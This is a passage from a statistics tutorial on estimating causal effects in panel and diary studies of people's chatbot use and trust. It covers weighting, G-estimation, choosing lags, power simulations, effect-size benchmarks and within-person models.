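Each bracket is 1 for heavy use and 0 for light use. Researchers usually estimate such a model by weighting people so that confounders no longer predict exposure. Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024) describe three steps in *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*.

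For each month, the analyst estimates each person's probability of heavy or light use from everything recorded beforehand, usually with logistic regression. Among people who used the chatbot heavily in the first month, those who were trusting and busy at the midpoint have a 0.8 probability of heavy use in the second month, and the others have a 0.2 probability.

**The analyst turns the probabilities into weights.** People whose use was unusual for their circumstances get larger weights. The simplest weight is 1 divided by the probability of the person's actual use. Analysts usually replace the 1 with the probability of that use given past use alone, which makes the weights less extreme. Half of the heavy users in the first month were also heavy users in the second, so this probability is 0.5. Those who were trusting and busy get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 if they used the chatbot heavily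 in the second month, and the others get 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The analyst then multiplies each person's weights across months. Here the first month's weight is 1 because use that month was random.

**Compare the weighted groups.** The analyst fits a weighted regression of final trust on use in each month, without including midpoint trust or workload.

| Use in month 1, month 2 | Trusting and busy: people × weight | Wary and unhurried: people × weight | Average final trust | Weighted average |
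|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, heavy | 80 × 0.625 = 50 | 20 × 2.5 = 50 | 60.0 | 54 |
| Heavy, light | 20 × 2.5 = 50 | 80 × 0.625 = 50 | 44.0 | 50 |
| Light, heavy | 40 × 0.4375 = 17.5 | 30 × 1.75 = 52.5 | 55.4 | 49 |
| Light, light | 10 × 3.25 = 32.5 | 120 × 0.8125 = 97.5 | 41.5 | 45 |

The weighted difference between heavy use in both months and light use in both is 54 − 45 = 9, which is the true effect. In each of the top two rows, 50 percent of the weighted people are trusting and busy, so midpoint trust no longer predicts use in the second month. The share is only 25 percent in the bottom two rows, and this gap preserves the effect of the first month's use.

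Weighting reduces precision because a few people get large weights. After weighting, the 100 people who used the chatbot heavily in both months provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted people. If someone's probability of using the chatbot as she did were only 0.02, her weight would be 25, and her answers could dominate the result.

### Structural nested mean models

Weighting works best when the exposure has only a few levels. For hours of use, the analyst has to estimate how likely each person's exact number of hours was, and the weights often become unstable. A structural nested mean model avoids this by describing the effect of each period's exposure separately, given the person's history up to then. Researchers fit it with G-estimation, which starts with the last exposure and works backwards.

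In the example, the analyst first compares people with the same past use, midpoint trust and workload, and finds that heavy use in the second month adds 4 points to final trust. She then subtracts 4 points from the final trust of everyone who used the chatbot heavily that month, which gives the trust they would have had if they had used it lightly. After the subtraction, heavy users in the first month average 50 and light users 45, so the first month's effect is 5 points. The two effects again add up to 9. The second comparison does not adjust for midpoint trust, so it keeps the part of the first month's effect that passes through midpoint trust.

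Many versions of G-estimation use one model to predict the exposure and another to predict the outcome. They are "doubly robust", meaning that in a large sample the estimate is correct if either model is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate may be worse than one from a simpler method. Researchers can also let the effect depend on a person's history, for example to test whether heavy use raises trust more among people who are still wary.

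### What these methods assume

Both methods need consistency, which the first section described, and exchangeability at every wave. Exchangeability means that among people with the same recorded history, those who go on to use the chatbot heavily have the same potential outcomes, on average, as those who don't. An unrecorded breakup that affects both use and trust violates this assumption, and so does random error in the trust scores.

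The last requirement is positivity, which means that heavy and light use must both be possible for people with any given history. An employee whose job requires constant chatbot use cannot be a light user, so analysts cannot learn from the data how light use would affect people like her. Analysts should look for estimated probabilities of heavy use close to 0 or 1 and check that the weighted groups have similar confounders.

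Unlike the RI-CLPM, these methods do not remove stable traits that nobody measured. *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (Blackwell and Yamauchi, 2021) explains that weighting allows past outcomes to affect later exposure but assumes that all stable confounders have been measured, while ordinary fixed-effects models remove stable confounders but generally assume that past outcomes do not affect later exposure.

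One solution is to give each person her own constant in the model that predicts exposure. If someone uses a chatbot heavily in 24 of 30 weeks, her usual probability of heavy use is about 0.8, and this figure reflects every stable influence on her use. The method needs many waves. In a four-wave panel, a person whose true probability of heavy use is 0.5 in each wave has a one-in-eight chance of being a heavy user in all four waves or in none, and the model then cannot estimate her constant. The method is therefore better suited to months of weekly logs than to a typical survey panel.

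Usami (2020), in *Within-Person Variability Score-Based Causal Inference*, proposes an alternative that needs only three waves of data. The researcher estimates each person's deviations from their usual level, as in the RI-CLPM, and then applies a marginal structural or structural nested mean model to those deviations. In simulations, this recovered the true effects well, while ignoring stable traits could cause severe bias. The method assumes that the researcher has measured every changing confounder and that a person's stable traits shift their score by the same amount at every wave. The second assumption may not hold for new chatbot users.

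### Weighting compared with path models

A path model can also deal with trust's double role, because it has an equation for every variable and the analyst can add up the relevant paths. If the paths in Du and Yu's RI-CLPM of student writers were causal, keeping a student's reliance on AI one point above its usual level for two waves would lower her confidence in the next wave by about 0.14 points. Of this, 0.098 would come from the more recent wave and 0.041 (0.098 × 0.42) would carry over from the earlier one.

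A path model has the disadvantage that more of its equations must be right. Mulder and colleagues compared weighting with path analysis, which uses linear equations like those of the RI-CLPM but has no random intercepts. They simulated a binary exposure at two waves, with a true joint effect of 0.72 and every confounder measured. The comparison therefore does not show whether weighting is better than the RI-CLPM when stable traits are unmeasured. The table gives the average error with 1,000 people, 10 percent of them exposed at each wave. The figures are from the corrected results in Mulder and colleagues' *Online Supplementary Materials* (2024).

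| Curved relationships that the analyst treated as straight | Weighting | Path analysis | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Between confounders and outcome | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Between confounders and exposure | −0.75 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Both of these, and among the confounders | 1.24 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

Weighting did much better when the analyst misjudged how the confounders affected the outcome, but it failed badly when she misjudged how they affected exposure. When half the people were exposed, both methods had errors of at most 0.03 in the first three rows. Neither method is safer in general, so it makes sense to choose the one whose equations the analyst can defend.

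The paper reports that path analysis usually had a smaller mean squared error, which combines bias and imprecision, than weighting. The supplement's table often shows the opposite, so the claim that path analysis is more precise is doubtful. For example, with no curved relationships and half of 1,000 people exposed, the mean squared error is 0.009 for weighting and 0.016 for path analysis.

Mulder and colleagues also applied both methods to 2,736 people in a Dutch panel to estimate how two years without smoking affects body weight. Path analysis estimated a gain of 0.69 kg (95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.34), and weighting estimated a loss of 1.87 kg (from −4.29 to 0.53). The two analyses adjusted for different confounders, because the path model could not easily combine the effects of categorical confounders, such as alcohol consumption, with those of the others and left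 them out. The panel had not recorded how much people ate, and the researchers warn against interpreting either result causally.

### Outcomes and timings that use cannot affect

Once a study is finished, researchers can look for confounders they missed by repeating the analysis with an outcome that chatbot use should not affect, such as satisfaction with the local bus service. If people become more satisfied with their buses after weeks of unusually heavy chatbot use, a likely explanation is that their mood affects both their use and their answers. Mood may then also explain a similar rise in their trust in chatbots. The check can detect only confounders that affect both outcomes. A heavy workload might raise trust in chatbots without changing anyone's opinion of buses, so a null result would not rule it out.

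Another check is whether future use predicts past beliefs, since next month's chatbot use cannot cause this month's trust. But this month's trust may well cause next month's use, so future use can predict past trust even when a study has measured every confounder. The study in the example has measured them all, and future use still predicts past trust very well. Among the first month's heavy users, 80 percent of those who remained heavy users had been trusting and busy at the midpoint, compared with 20 percent of those who switched to light use.

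The check is more informative when something other than people's beliefs determines when they start using an assistant. Suppose an employer gives chatbot licences to its departments on dates fixed in advance. If trust starts rising in a department a month before its licences arrive, the licences cannot be the direct cause. The staff may have heard about the plan, or the employer may have chosen departments that were already becoming keener on AI.

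### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how much an unmeasured confounder would have to matter to change the conclusion. For a confounder that is either present or absent, such as a recent breakup, a simple formula is:

bias = effect of the confounder on trust × difference in how common it is between heavy and light users

The bias from an unmeasured confounder, such as a recent breakup, equals its effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common it is between heavy and light users. Both quantities are for people with the same measured history, and the formula assumes that the confounder affects heavy and light users equally. Suppose a study estimates that heavy use raises trust in chatbots by 4 points. If a breakup raises trust by 10 points, breakups would have to be 40 percentage points more common among heavy users to explain the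 whole estimate. If a breakup raises trust by only 3 points, breakups could not explain the whole estimate even if every heavy user had gone through one and no light user had.

Researchers can judge whether such figures are plausible by comparing them with the confounders they measured. If a heavy workload raises trust by 6 points and is 15 percentage points more common among heavy users, it would account for 0.9 points. A missing confounder would need to account for more than four times as much to explain the estimate. Several missing confounders could together account for that much, so the comparison should cover their combined influence.

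### Modelling a confounder nobody measured

Yu and Finkel (2026), in *Controlling for Time-Varying Confounding in the Longitudinal Fixed-Effects Model*, propose adding an unobserved variable to the model to represent all stable and changing confounders together. This variable affects both the exposure and the outcome in every wave, and part of it carries over from one wave to the next. The amount that carries over indicates how stable the combined confounders are. The model needs at least three waves.

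In simulations with 500 people, four waves and a true effect of 0.4, the fixed-effects models' estimates were wrong by up to 55 percent when a confounder changed over time. The new model's estimates were much closer, but when there was no confounding, it gave a biased estimate and failed to produce a solution in 85 percent of the samples.

Yu and Finkel therefore recommend using the model to check a fixed-effects analysis, not to replace it. In data on American schoolchildren, a fixed-effects model associated a higher body mass index with slightly lower maths scores among boys (−0.03 SD per SD). The new model's estimate was 0.01, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that changing confounders may have produced the original association. For girls, the two estimates differed by a similar amount but not significantly, so the check was inconclusive.

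For chatbot research, the model's main limitation is that it allows exposure to affect the outcome only within the same wave and assumes that the outcome never affects later exposure. The second assumption is false if trust leads people to use chatbots more. Yu and Finkel mention a related test by Kenny and McCoach (2025) for whether an unmeasured changing variable could explain the whole association between two measures in a cross-lagged design. The test requires some features of the process to stay constant over time.

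### The two-stage LM-Wald test

*Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* proposes searching the RI-CLPM for signs of missing confounders. The researcher fits the model and uses a Lagrange multiplier (LM) test to estimate how much each omitted path or correlation would improve the fit. She keeps the 25 most promising candidates and discards any that make no sense, such as a path from a later wave to an earlier one. She then adds the rest one at a time and keeps those that differ significantly from zero in a Wald test. If the cross-lagged effects change substantially after these additions, the original estimates may be biased.

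The method found the omitted links in simulations, but the paper's real example is less convincing. In three waves of Dutch data on agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, adding the links the method found greatly improved the fit. The paper concludes that the influence of attitudes on agreeableness became weaker, but in its table the path from attitudes in the first wave to agreeableness in the second changed from a nonsignificant 0.121 to a significant −0.096.

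The test can detect only confounding that makes the model fit badly. In the previous section's example of slowly changing confounders, the RI-CLPM fitted three waves perfectly while giving false effects of up to 0.052, so the test would have missed the confounding. When the test does detect a problem, the result doesn't show whether the cause is a missing confounder, measurement error or a mistake in the model.

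Searching many candidate links also produces false positives. If 25 unnecessary links each had a 5 percent chance of passing the Wald test, 1.25 would pass on average, and selecting links that looked promising in the same data makes false positives more likely. The paper warns about overfitting and small samples, and recommends cross-validation. A researcher with a large panel could search for links in one half of the participants and test them in the other.

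## Choosing the interval, the number of waves and the sample size

The size of a lagged effect depends on the lag. Du and Yu, for example, estimated the path from confidence to reliance using surveys that students answered about 9 or 21 weeks apart. Surveys a week or a year apart might have given a very different estimate for the same students. Gollob and Reichardt argued in *Taking Account of Time Lags in Causal Models* (1987) that "one must study many different lags to understand causal effects fully". Selig, Preacher and Little (2012) quote them with approval in *Modeling Time-Dependent Association in Longitudinal Data* and describe a simulation from 1970 in which a positive effect appeared negative at some lags.

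An effect needs time to develop and then usually fades, so a survey can come too early or too late to find it. Sukpan and Kuiper (2023) point out in *How to Evaluate Causal Dominance Hypotheses in Lagged Effects Models* that random intercepts do not solve this problem. These intercepts remove people's stable levels, but the lagged paths still describe effects over whatever interval the researcher chose.

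### One process at several intervals

The panel models in earlier sections jump from one wave to the next. A continuous-time model instead describes how fast each variable is changing at every moment, which allows a researcher to work out what a panel would find at any interval. Suppose that use and belief are deviations from a person's usual level, in within-person SDs, and that time is in weeks:

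rate of change of use = −0.5 × use

rate of change of belief = −0.1 × belief + 0.1 × use

Extra use fades at a rate of 0.5 a week and belief at 0.1, while extra use pushes belief up at a rate of 0.1. Random events also affect both variables, but the equations leave them out. The share of extra use left after t weeks is e^(−0.5t), where e is about 2.718. After one week, 61 percent is left, rather than half, because the loss slows as the deviation shrinks.

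If a woman's use is one SD above its usual level today and her belief is at its usual level, the expected rise in her belief t weeks later is:

lagged effect = 0.1 × (e^(−0.1t) − e^(−0.5t)) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1)

| Interval | Share of extra use left | Share of a belief deviation left | Lagged effect of use on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93% | 99% | 0.014 |
| 1 week | 61% | 90% | 0.075 |
| 4 weeks | 14% | 67% | 0.134 |
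| 17 weeks | 0.02% | 18% | 0.046 |
| 1 year | 0% | 0.6% | 0.001 |

The effect peaks at 0.134 after about four weeks. Driver warns in *Inference With Cross-Lagged Effects* against interpreting such a peak as the time when the cause acts most strongly. Here, each unit of extra use always adds to belief at the same rate. Belief rises while the remaining extra use adds to it faster than belief fades, and then it falls.

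Suppose four research teams study this process, each with 400 people and two waves, and can observe everyone's deviations without error. The teams with one-week and four-week intervals would each have about a 96 percent chance of a significant result, but the four-week estimate would typically be almost twice as large. The chance would be 15 percent for the team with a 17-week interval and 5 percent for the team with a one-year interval, and 5 percent is also the chance if use had no effect. A reviewer might conclude that two teams disagreed about the size of the effect and two failed to replicate it, although all four studied the same process.

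The near-zero effect after a year describes a single burst of extra use that soon fades. A year of heavy use would still change belief. If the woman kept her use one SD above its usual level, her belief would rise until its fading balanced the push from the extra use, which happens when belief is one SD above its own usual level. After a year, it would have made 99 percent of that rise. A researcher can calculate this cumulative effect from the rates if the model is right, but cannot read it off the one-year path.

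Long intervals can also hide intermediate steps. Driver gives the example of three people who pass on news by daily post. The first writes to the second, who writes to the third the next day. A researcher who checks every two days would see the news reach both the second and the third within one interval, and might infer that the first writes to the third directly.

The same can happen if chatbot use weakens someone's habit of checking answers, which then raises their trust. A panel may show a path from use to later trust, even after adjusting for earlier checking, when use has no direct effect on trust. In a continuous version of Driver's example, the first variable affects the third only through the second, yet its lagged effect on the third is 0.18 after one unit of time. Checking whether a lagged path is zero at one interval is therefore a poor way to test for a direct effect. A researcher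 can test for one better by setting the corresponding rate to zero in a continuous-time model.

### Finding a suitable interval

Dormann and Griffin (2015), in *Optimal Time Lags in Panel Studies*, define the optimal lag as the one that gives the largest lagged effect after adjusting for the outcome's earlier value. If use affects belief but belief does not affect use, the optimal lag depends only on how fast the two variables fade:

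optimal lag = ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 4.02 weeks

Doubling the strength of the push would double every lagged effect in the table but would not move the peak. If belief also pushed use up at a rate of 0.1, the effects in both directions would peak slightly later, at 4.3 weeks.

In the example, any interval between two and eight weeks gives at least 80 percent of the maximum effect, so a researcher does not need to choose the peak interval exactly.

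A smaller effect over a short interval can also be at least as easy to detect as a larger effect over a long one, because beliefs change less for other reasons over a short interval. With perfect measurement, a study would need about 220 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at an interval of one week, 180 at two weeks, 230 at four weeks and 3,700 at 17 weeks. Random error in the belief scores makes the best interval somewhat longer, because it adds as much noise to a one-week change as to a four-week change.

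Researchers rarely know the fading rates in advance. Dormann and Griffin recommend estimating them in a "shortitudinal" pilot, a small panel study with waves close together. Researchers choose a short interval over which both variables could plausibly change and survey a random subsample of the main study's participants. They measure likely confounders, allow for measurement error, and estimate the carryover and lagged effects, which they use to calculate when to hold the next wave. Dormann and Griffin think the waves in many panels are too far apart, but that less than a day is too short for many psychological variables.

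Stable differences between people can distort the results of such a pilot. Dormann and Griffin reanalysed data on daily hassles and depression from 554 boys aged seven to nine, collected in four waves two months apart. Using the first two waves, they estimated an optimal lag of 3.5 months for the effect of hassles on depression. The effect rose from 0.159 after two months to 0.176 after four, close to the predicted 0.181. But the same calculation with waves six months apart gave an optimal lag of 6.3 months.

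Adding unmeasured stable influences to the model reduced the optimal lag to 1.6 months and the effect of hassles to 0.019, which was no longer significant. In a model that leaves out stable differences, they appear as slow fading, so the recommended interval is too long. A pilot therefore needs at least three waves so that the model can include stable differences.

Researchers can also space the waves of a panel unevenly. Surveys in weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12 give three lags (4, 8 and 12 weeks), while surveys in weeks 0, 1, 4 and 12 give six (1, 3, 4, 8, 11 and 12 weeks). A continuous-time model can use all six to estimate one set of rates, whereas an RI-CLPM with paths constrained to be equal across waves would treat a one-week gap and an eight-week gap as the same.

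The continuous-time model usually assumes constant rates, which may be wrong. Du and Yu's students, for instance, changed about as little over a 21-week summer gap as over nine weeks of term. The effect of another event, such as a major chatbot update, could also look like an effect of the interval if every short gap falls before the event and the long gap falls after it. Giving a random half of the participants the reverse schedule, with waves in weeks 0, 8, 11 and 12, would help to separate the two effects.

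Selig and colleagues propose going further and giving each participant a different lag, preferably at random. Each person answers two surveys, and the analyst fits:

later belief = b₀ + b₁ × use + b₂ × lag + b₃ × use × lag

The coefficient b₃ shows how much the association between use and later belief changes with each extra week. The association may rise and then fall, so the analyst can add terms with the square of the lag. Accidental variation in timing is less useful than random variation, because people who are hard to schedule may differ from the rest. In the study of American families that Selig and colleagues analyse, for example, researchers planned visits about 10 months apart, but the actual gaps ranged from 6 to 17 months. Even with random lags, two surveys per person cannot remove stable differences between people, so this design works best when the researcher also randomises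 use.

### Effects within a single wave

If a wrong answer lowers someone's trust in a chatbot within minutes, monthly surveys will record the cause and the effect in the same wave. The RI-CLPM allows chatbot use and trust to correlate within a wave but to affect each other only between waves, so an immediate effect can appear in its estimates as a lagged one.

Suppose one unit of extra use raises trust by 0.3 units in the same wave and has no separate effect later. Suppose also that half of any extra use carries over to the next wave. If someone's use is one unit above its usual level in March, it will on average be 0.5 units above that level in April, which raises their April trust by 0.15 units. The RI-CLPM would estimate a lagged effect of 0.15 from March use to April trust, although the immediate effect of April use explains all of it. If no extra use carried over, the estimated lagged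 effect would be zero, even though use would still raise trust by 0.3 units in the same wave.

Comparing how well models fit often cannot show whether effects are lagged or occur within the same wave. Muthén and Asparouhov (2024), in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, describe six models for three waves of data that have the same number of parameters and fit equally well. One has only lagged effects between the two variables, while another has same-wave effects in both directions and no cross-lagged effects. The models remain equivalent when all six include random intercepts.

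Muthén and Asparouhov then reanalysed five datasets, comparing the RI-CLPM with a model that allows both lagged and same-wave effects.

| Data | Effects in the RI-CLPM | Effects when the model also allows same-wave effects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem and depression, 663 people, every 2 months | Depression on later self-esteem | Depression on later self-esteem; self-esteem on depression in the same wave |
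| Grades and academic self-concept, about 940 French students, mostly every 3 months | Grades on later self-concept | Grades on self-concept in the same wave |
| Self-esteem and depression, 404 students, yearly | None | Depression on self-esteem in the same wave |
| Depression and disability, 753 people, yearly | Each on the other later | Depression on later disability; disability on depression in the same wave |
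| Self-esteem and depression, 8,259 people, every 2 years | Each on the other later | Self-esteem on later depression; depression on self-esteem in the same wave |

The models fitted about equally well, but the second gave a same-wave effect in every dataset. The result for grades is easy to believe, because students may already know this term's grades when they rate their ability, and last term's grades may matter less. Muthén and Asparouhov conclude that panel data can often support the direction of an effect but not its timing, and that researchers cannot rely on the RI-CLPM to establish a lagged effect.

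Their alternative model also makes the doubtful assumption that no outside event affects both variables in the same wave. A work deadline that affected both use and trust would violate it. A model that allowed for both same-wave effects and outside events failed in three of the five datasets. If a model allows a same-wave effect in only one direction, its fit can't show whether that direction is right. In simulations where self-esteem affected depression, a model in which depression affected self-esteem fitted exactly as well and gave significant effects in the wrong direction. Muthén and Asparouhov therefore suggest reporting the results of all the main models.

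Better questions and shorter intervals can help more than the choice of model. If participants report their chatbot use over the past week and their trust at this moment, most of the use came before the reported trust, so even an association within one wave has an order in time, though it may still be confounded. Time-stamped logs make the order clearer. The reference period also affects what a lagged path means. In the Tübingen panel, participants report their use over the past two months and the waves are two months apart, so a path from use at one wave to trust at the next relates trust to use two to four months earlier.

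### How many waves

Adding waves beyond the minimum of three makes the RI-CLPM's estimates more precise, and so does adding people. In simulations by Muthén and Asparouhov, adding a fifth wave to a four-wave study reduced the standard error of a same-wave effect by 5 to 10 percent. Keeping four waves but recruiting a quarter more people would add the same number of questionnaires and reduce the standard error by about 11 percent.

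The stronger reasons for adding waves are that they provide more lags, let researchers test whether paths stay constant and lengthen the study. Length matters because slow fading looks like a stable difference in a short study. Suppose that half the variance in belief is stable and deviations fade at a rate of 0.1 a week, as in the example. With three weekly waves, the true carryover from one wave to the next is 0.905. Overestimating it by 0.025 would reduce the estimated stable share from 50 to 32 percent, given the same correlation between neighbouring waves. With waves four weeks apart, the same error would reduce the estimate only to 46 percent.

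A study of chatbot users might combine a few waves close together with others months later. The early waves could reveal effects that appear within weeks, and the later ones would help separate slow change from stable levels. Each new wave gives people another chance to drop out, so a wave is worth adding only if it will help answer the research question.

### Planning the sample size with simulations

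Power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a stated size exists. No simple formula gives it for the RI-CLPM, so researchers usually estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which means generating many artificial datasets and analysing each one. *Frequently Asked Questions*, an online guide to the model, cites a 2023 article by Jeroen Mulder on powRICLPM, an R package that automates the process. An analysis involves these steps:

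1. Choose the smallest effect worth detecting at the planned interval. Suppose that this is 0.2 points of trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each extra hour of use four weeks earlier. If use varies within people with an SD of 3 hours and trust with an SD of 8 points, the standardised effect is 0.2 × 3 ÷ 8 = 0.075.
2. Set the other values the model needs, including the stable share of the variance, the correlation between people's usual levels, the carryover of each variable and their correlation within a wave. Pilot data can suggest values, but it is wise to try less favourable ones too.
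3. List the sample sizes and numbers of waves that the budget allows.
4. For each combination, generate at least 1,000 datasets and fit the RI-CLPM to every one.
5. Calculate the share of datasets in which the path is significant. This is the estimated power, and with 1,000 datasets its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. Also check how often the model gave impossible estimates and how wide the confidence intervals were.
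6. Choose a design that reaches the target, often 80 percent, under the less favourable values, and then recruit extra people to allow for dropout.

The calculation assumes that the fitted model is correct, so a study with high power can still be confounded.

### Benchmarks for the size of an effect

Researchers who are unsure of the smallest effect worth detecting often use a benchmark. In *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects*, Orth, Meier and colleagues (2022) suggest treating standardised effects of 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large. They collected results for 174 samples from articles published in 12 psychology journals between 2015 and 2020. The benchmarks are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the absolute values of 1,028 effects from the CLPM. The same percentiles for 302 effects from the RI-CLPM were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11. Orth and colleagues recommend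 the same benchmarks for both models because their effects did not differ significantly.

These benchmarks suit lagged effects better than the usual standards for correlations, under which 0.10 is small and 0.50 is large. A lagged effect is usually much smaller than a correlation because the outcome's earlier score already predicts much of its later score. By these benchmarks, Du and Yu's path of −0.085 from reliance to confidence is between medium and large. Their path of −0.276 from confidence to reliance is larger than 95 percent of the published RI-CLPM effects.

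However, the benchmarks describe what journals have published, not which effects are real or important. Many of the CLPM effects may come partly from stable differences between people. By these benchmarks, the false effect of 0.115 in the example from an earlier section would count as almost large. Orth and colleagues found 146 effects that researchers had estimated with both models. The average effects were nearly identical, but the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37, so the models often disagreed about a particular pair of variables.

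Random error also inflates the benchmarks, because ignoring the sign turns every negative error into a positive one. If the true effect were zero, a study with a standard error of 0.048, like Du and Yu's for the path from reliance to confidence, would still produce an estimate of at least 0.03 in either direction about half the time. Selective publication could inflate the benchmarks further. Orth and colleagues found no significant evidence of it, but their test detects a lopsided distribution of effects, so it could miss selective publication if journals favoured significant positive and negative results equally.

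The benchmarks also don't account for the lag, which had a median of one year in these studies. In this section's example, the same process would produce a medium effect after one week, a large one after four weeks, a small-to-medium one after 17 weeks and almost none after a year. Orth and colleagues found no reliable relationship between lag and effect size across their studies. This is consistent with the example because the studies covered hundreds of pairs of variables whose effects may peak at very different times.

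### Power calculated after a study

Du and Yu chose their sample size without a formal power analysis and ran simulations after they had their results. They treated their estimates as the true values, generated 2,000 datasets of 387 students and fitted the RI-CLPM to each dataset. The path of −0.085 from reliance to confidence was significant in 53 percent of them. They then repeated the simulation for other sample sizes.

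| Students | Power for reliance to later confidence (−0.085) | Power for confidence to later reliance (−0.276) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 28% | 96% |
| 298 | 44% | 99.9% |
| 387 | 53% | 100% |
| 500 | 62% | 100% |
| 700 | 81% | Not simulated |
| 1,000 | 90% | Not simulated |

A new study would therefore need about 700 students for an 80 percent chance of detecting a path of −0.085. If it lost as many students as Du and Yu's did, it would have to recruit about 910 for 700 to answer all four waves. Fewer would be enough if the analysis also included students who missed some waves.

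Du and Yu use their power estimate of 53 percent to argue that their nonsignificant result is not evidence against erosion, the theory that relying on AI lowers students' confidence. They are right, but the confidence interval from −0.18 to +0.01 already shows this. Power calculated from the observed estimate mostly restates the p value. A p value of 0.05 corresponds to power of about 50 percent, 0.20 to about 25 percent and 0.50 to about 10 percent, so a study with a nonsignificant result will nearly always seem to have low power. Du and Yu's p value of 0.072 corresponds to about 44 percent. Their simulation probably gave a higher figure because the simulated students had no missing answers.

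The confidence interval is more informative than power calculated from the estimate because it shows which effects the data can rule out. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 0.005 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.02, and another estimates 0.10 with an interval from −0.19 to 0.39. Both have a p value of about 0.50, so power calculated from either estimate would be about 10 percent. But the first study rules out even a small effect by Orth and colleagues' benchmarks, while the second rules out very little.

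The simulation is more useful for planning the next study, but the figure of 700 students applies only if the true path is close to −0.085. The required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In a study otherwise like Du and Yu's, detecting a path of −0.15 would take about 220 students, and a path of −0.05 would take about 2,000. Their interval for the path includes both values, so a researcher planning a replication should base the sample size on the smallest loss of confidence that would change how a university teaches writing. If that were a standardised effect of 0.03, she would need about 5,600 students.

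## Analysing daily diaries and other frequent measurements

Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a source may stop trusting it that evening and trust it again by the weekend. Surveys two months apart would miss both changes. To follow such changes, researchers use daily diaries, usually a short questionnaire every evening for a week or more, or experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day.

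Diaries suit questions about how a person's days differ. To study trust after an error, researchers can ask participants every evening whether they noticed an error and how much they trust the chatbot now. To study reliance on busy days, researchers can ask about workload and how many tasks participants gave the chatbot.

Mood needs to be measured more than once a day. A person may open a companion app because she feels low and then feel better for an hour, so a single evening rating would mix the cause of her use with its effect. *Predictors of affect across social contexts*, which combines existing diary datasets, warns that emotional responses to company may fade within hours and that people may choose company according to their mood. A chatbot study would need ratings shortly before and after conversations, and at similar moments without a conversation, because low moods often lift by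 themselves.

Like other short studies, diaries miss slow change, such as a drift in political opinion. If chatbot use raised support for a policy by 3 points out of 100 over a year, it would add only about 0.12 points in two weeks. If each person's daily answers also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study comparing the first day with the last would need about 30,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

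### Usual use and today's use

The within-between model splits each day's chatbot use into the person's average over the diary, M(i), and that day's departure from it, and gives each part its own coefficient:

Trust(i, t) = g + B × M(i) + W × [Use(i, t) − M(i)] + u(i) + e(i, t)

B measures how trust differs between people with different average use, and W measures how one person's trust differs between her heavier and lighter days. u(i) is the gap between a person's usual trust and the level predicted from her average use, and e(i, t) is the effect of everything else on her trust that day.

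Suppose that g = 40, B = 4 and W = −2, with use in hours. Nadia averages 2 hours a day and has u = 3, so her usual trust is 40 + 8 + 3 = 51. On Tuesday she uses the chatbot for 3.5 hours, so her predicted trust is 51 − 2 × 1.5 = 48. Other things being equal, someone who averages an hour more than Nadia would usually be 4 points more trusting than her, but Nadia herself is 2 points less trusting than usual on a day when she exceeds her own average by an hour.

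If the analyst instead enters raw daily use with a single coefficient, that coefficient mixes B and W, like the pooled slope for the three users in the first section.

The model relates trust to use on the same day. To study next-day effects, the analyst replaces today's departure in use with yesterday's and adds yesterday's departure in trust as a predictor.

### Slopes that differ between people

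Researchers who use a single W assume that an extra hour affects everyone equally. They can relax this assumption by replacing W with W + s(i), where s(i) is person i's slope minus the average slope. They can then test whether characteristics such as experience with chatbots predict people's slopes.

An average slope near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. Suppose an extra hour of chatbot use raises trust by 3 points in half the participants, who use it for tasks it does well, and lowers trust by 3 points in the other half, who keep catching mistakes. The average effect is zero, so a paper that reported only the average would wrongly conclude that use has no effect on trust.

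Fitting a separate line to each person's diary exaggerates how much people's slopes differ. With 14 days and no effect on anyone, a person's standardised slope would still have a standard error of about 0.28, so slopes of +0.3 and −0.3 would be common. A multilevel model estimates how much the slopes vary beyond this noise. Readers should look for that estimate, the SD of the slopes, alongside the average slope.

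Opposite effects can also occur within one person. *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work* (2025), a daily diary study of employees, links AI use to both knowledge gain and information overload on the same workday. A study that measured only overall satisfaction might find no effect because the two cancelled out.

### Carryover in short diaries

Subtracting each person's observed average causes a problem when the model also includes yesterday's score. The average includes every day's score, so an unusually trusting Wednesday raises it and makes Tuesday's score look lower by comparison. This creates a negative link between neighbouring days and hides some of the carryover. The approximate bias, which economists call Nickell bias, is:

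bias = −(1 + carryover) ÷ (T − 1)

T is the number of days. For a true carryover of 0.3:

| Days | Bias | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| 14 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| 60 | −0.02 | 0.28 |

Recruiting more people does not reduce the bias, because it arises within each person's diary. In a one-week study, researchers could wrongly conclude that trust recovers almost completely overnight. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) explains that the problem affects any predictor that depends on earlier random changes in the outcome. If people use a chatbot less the day after it disappoints them, the estimated effect of use can therefore be biased too.

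The choice of method also depends on the question. In *To center or not to center?*, Hamaker and Grasman (2015) found in simulations that subtracting each person's observed average from their scores biases the estimate of average carryover downwards, but works better than using raw scores for testing whether a personal characteristic predicts who has more carryover.

A short diary also pulls the between-person coefficient, B, towards W, because a few days give only a rough measure of someone's usual use. If 47 percent of the variance in daily use lies between people and the daily departures are independent, Nadia's model would estimate B at about 3.2 after seven days and 3.6 after 14, instead of 4.

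### Dynamic structural equation models

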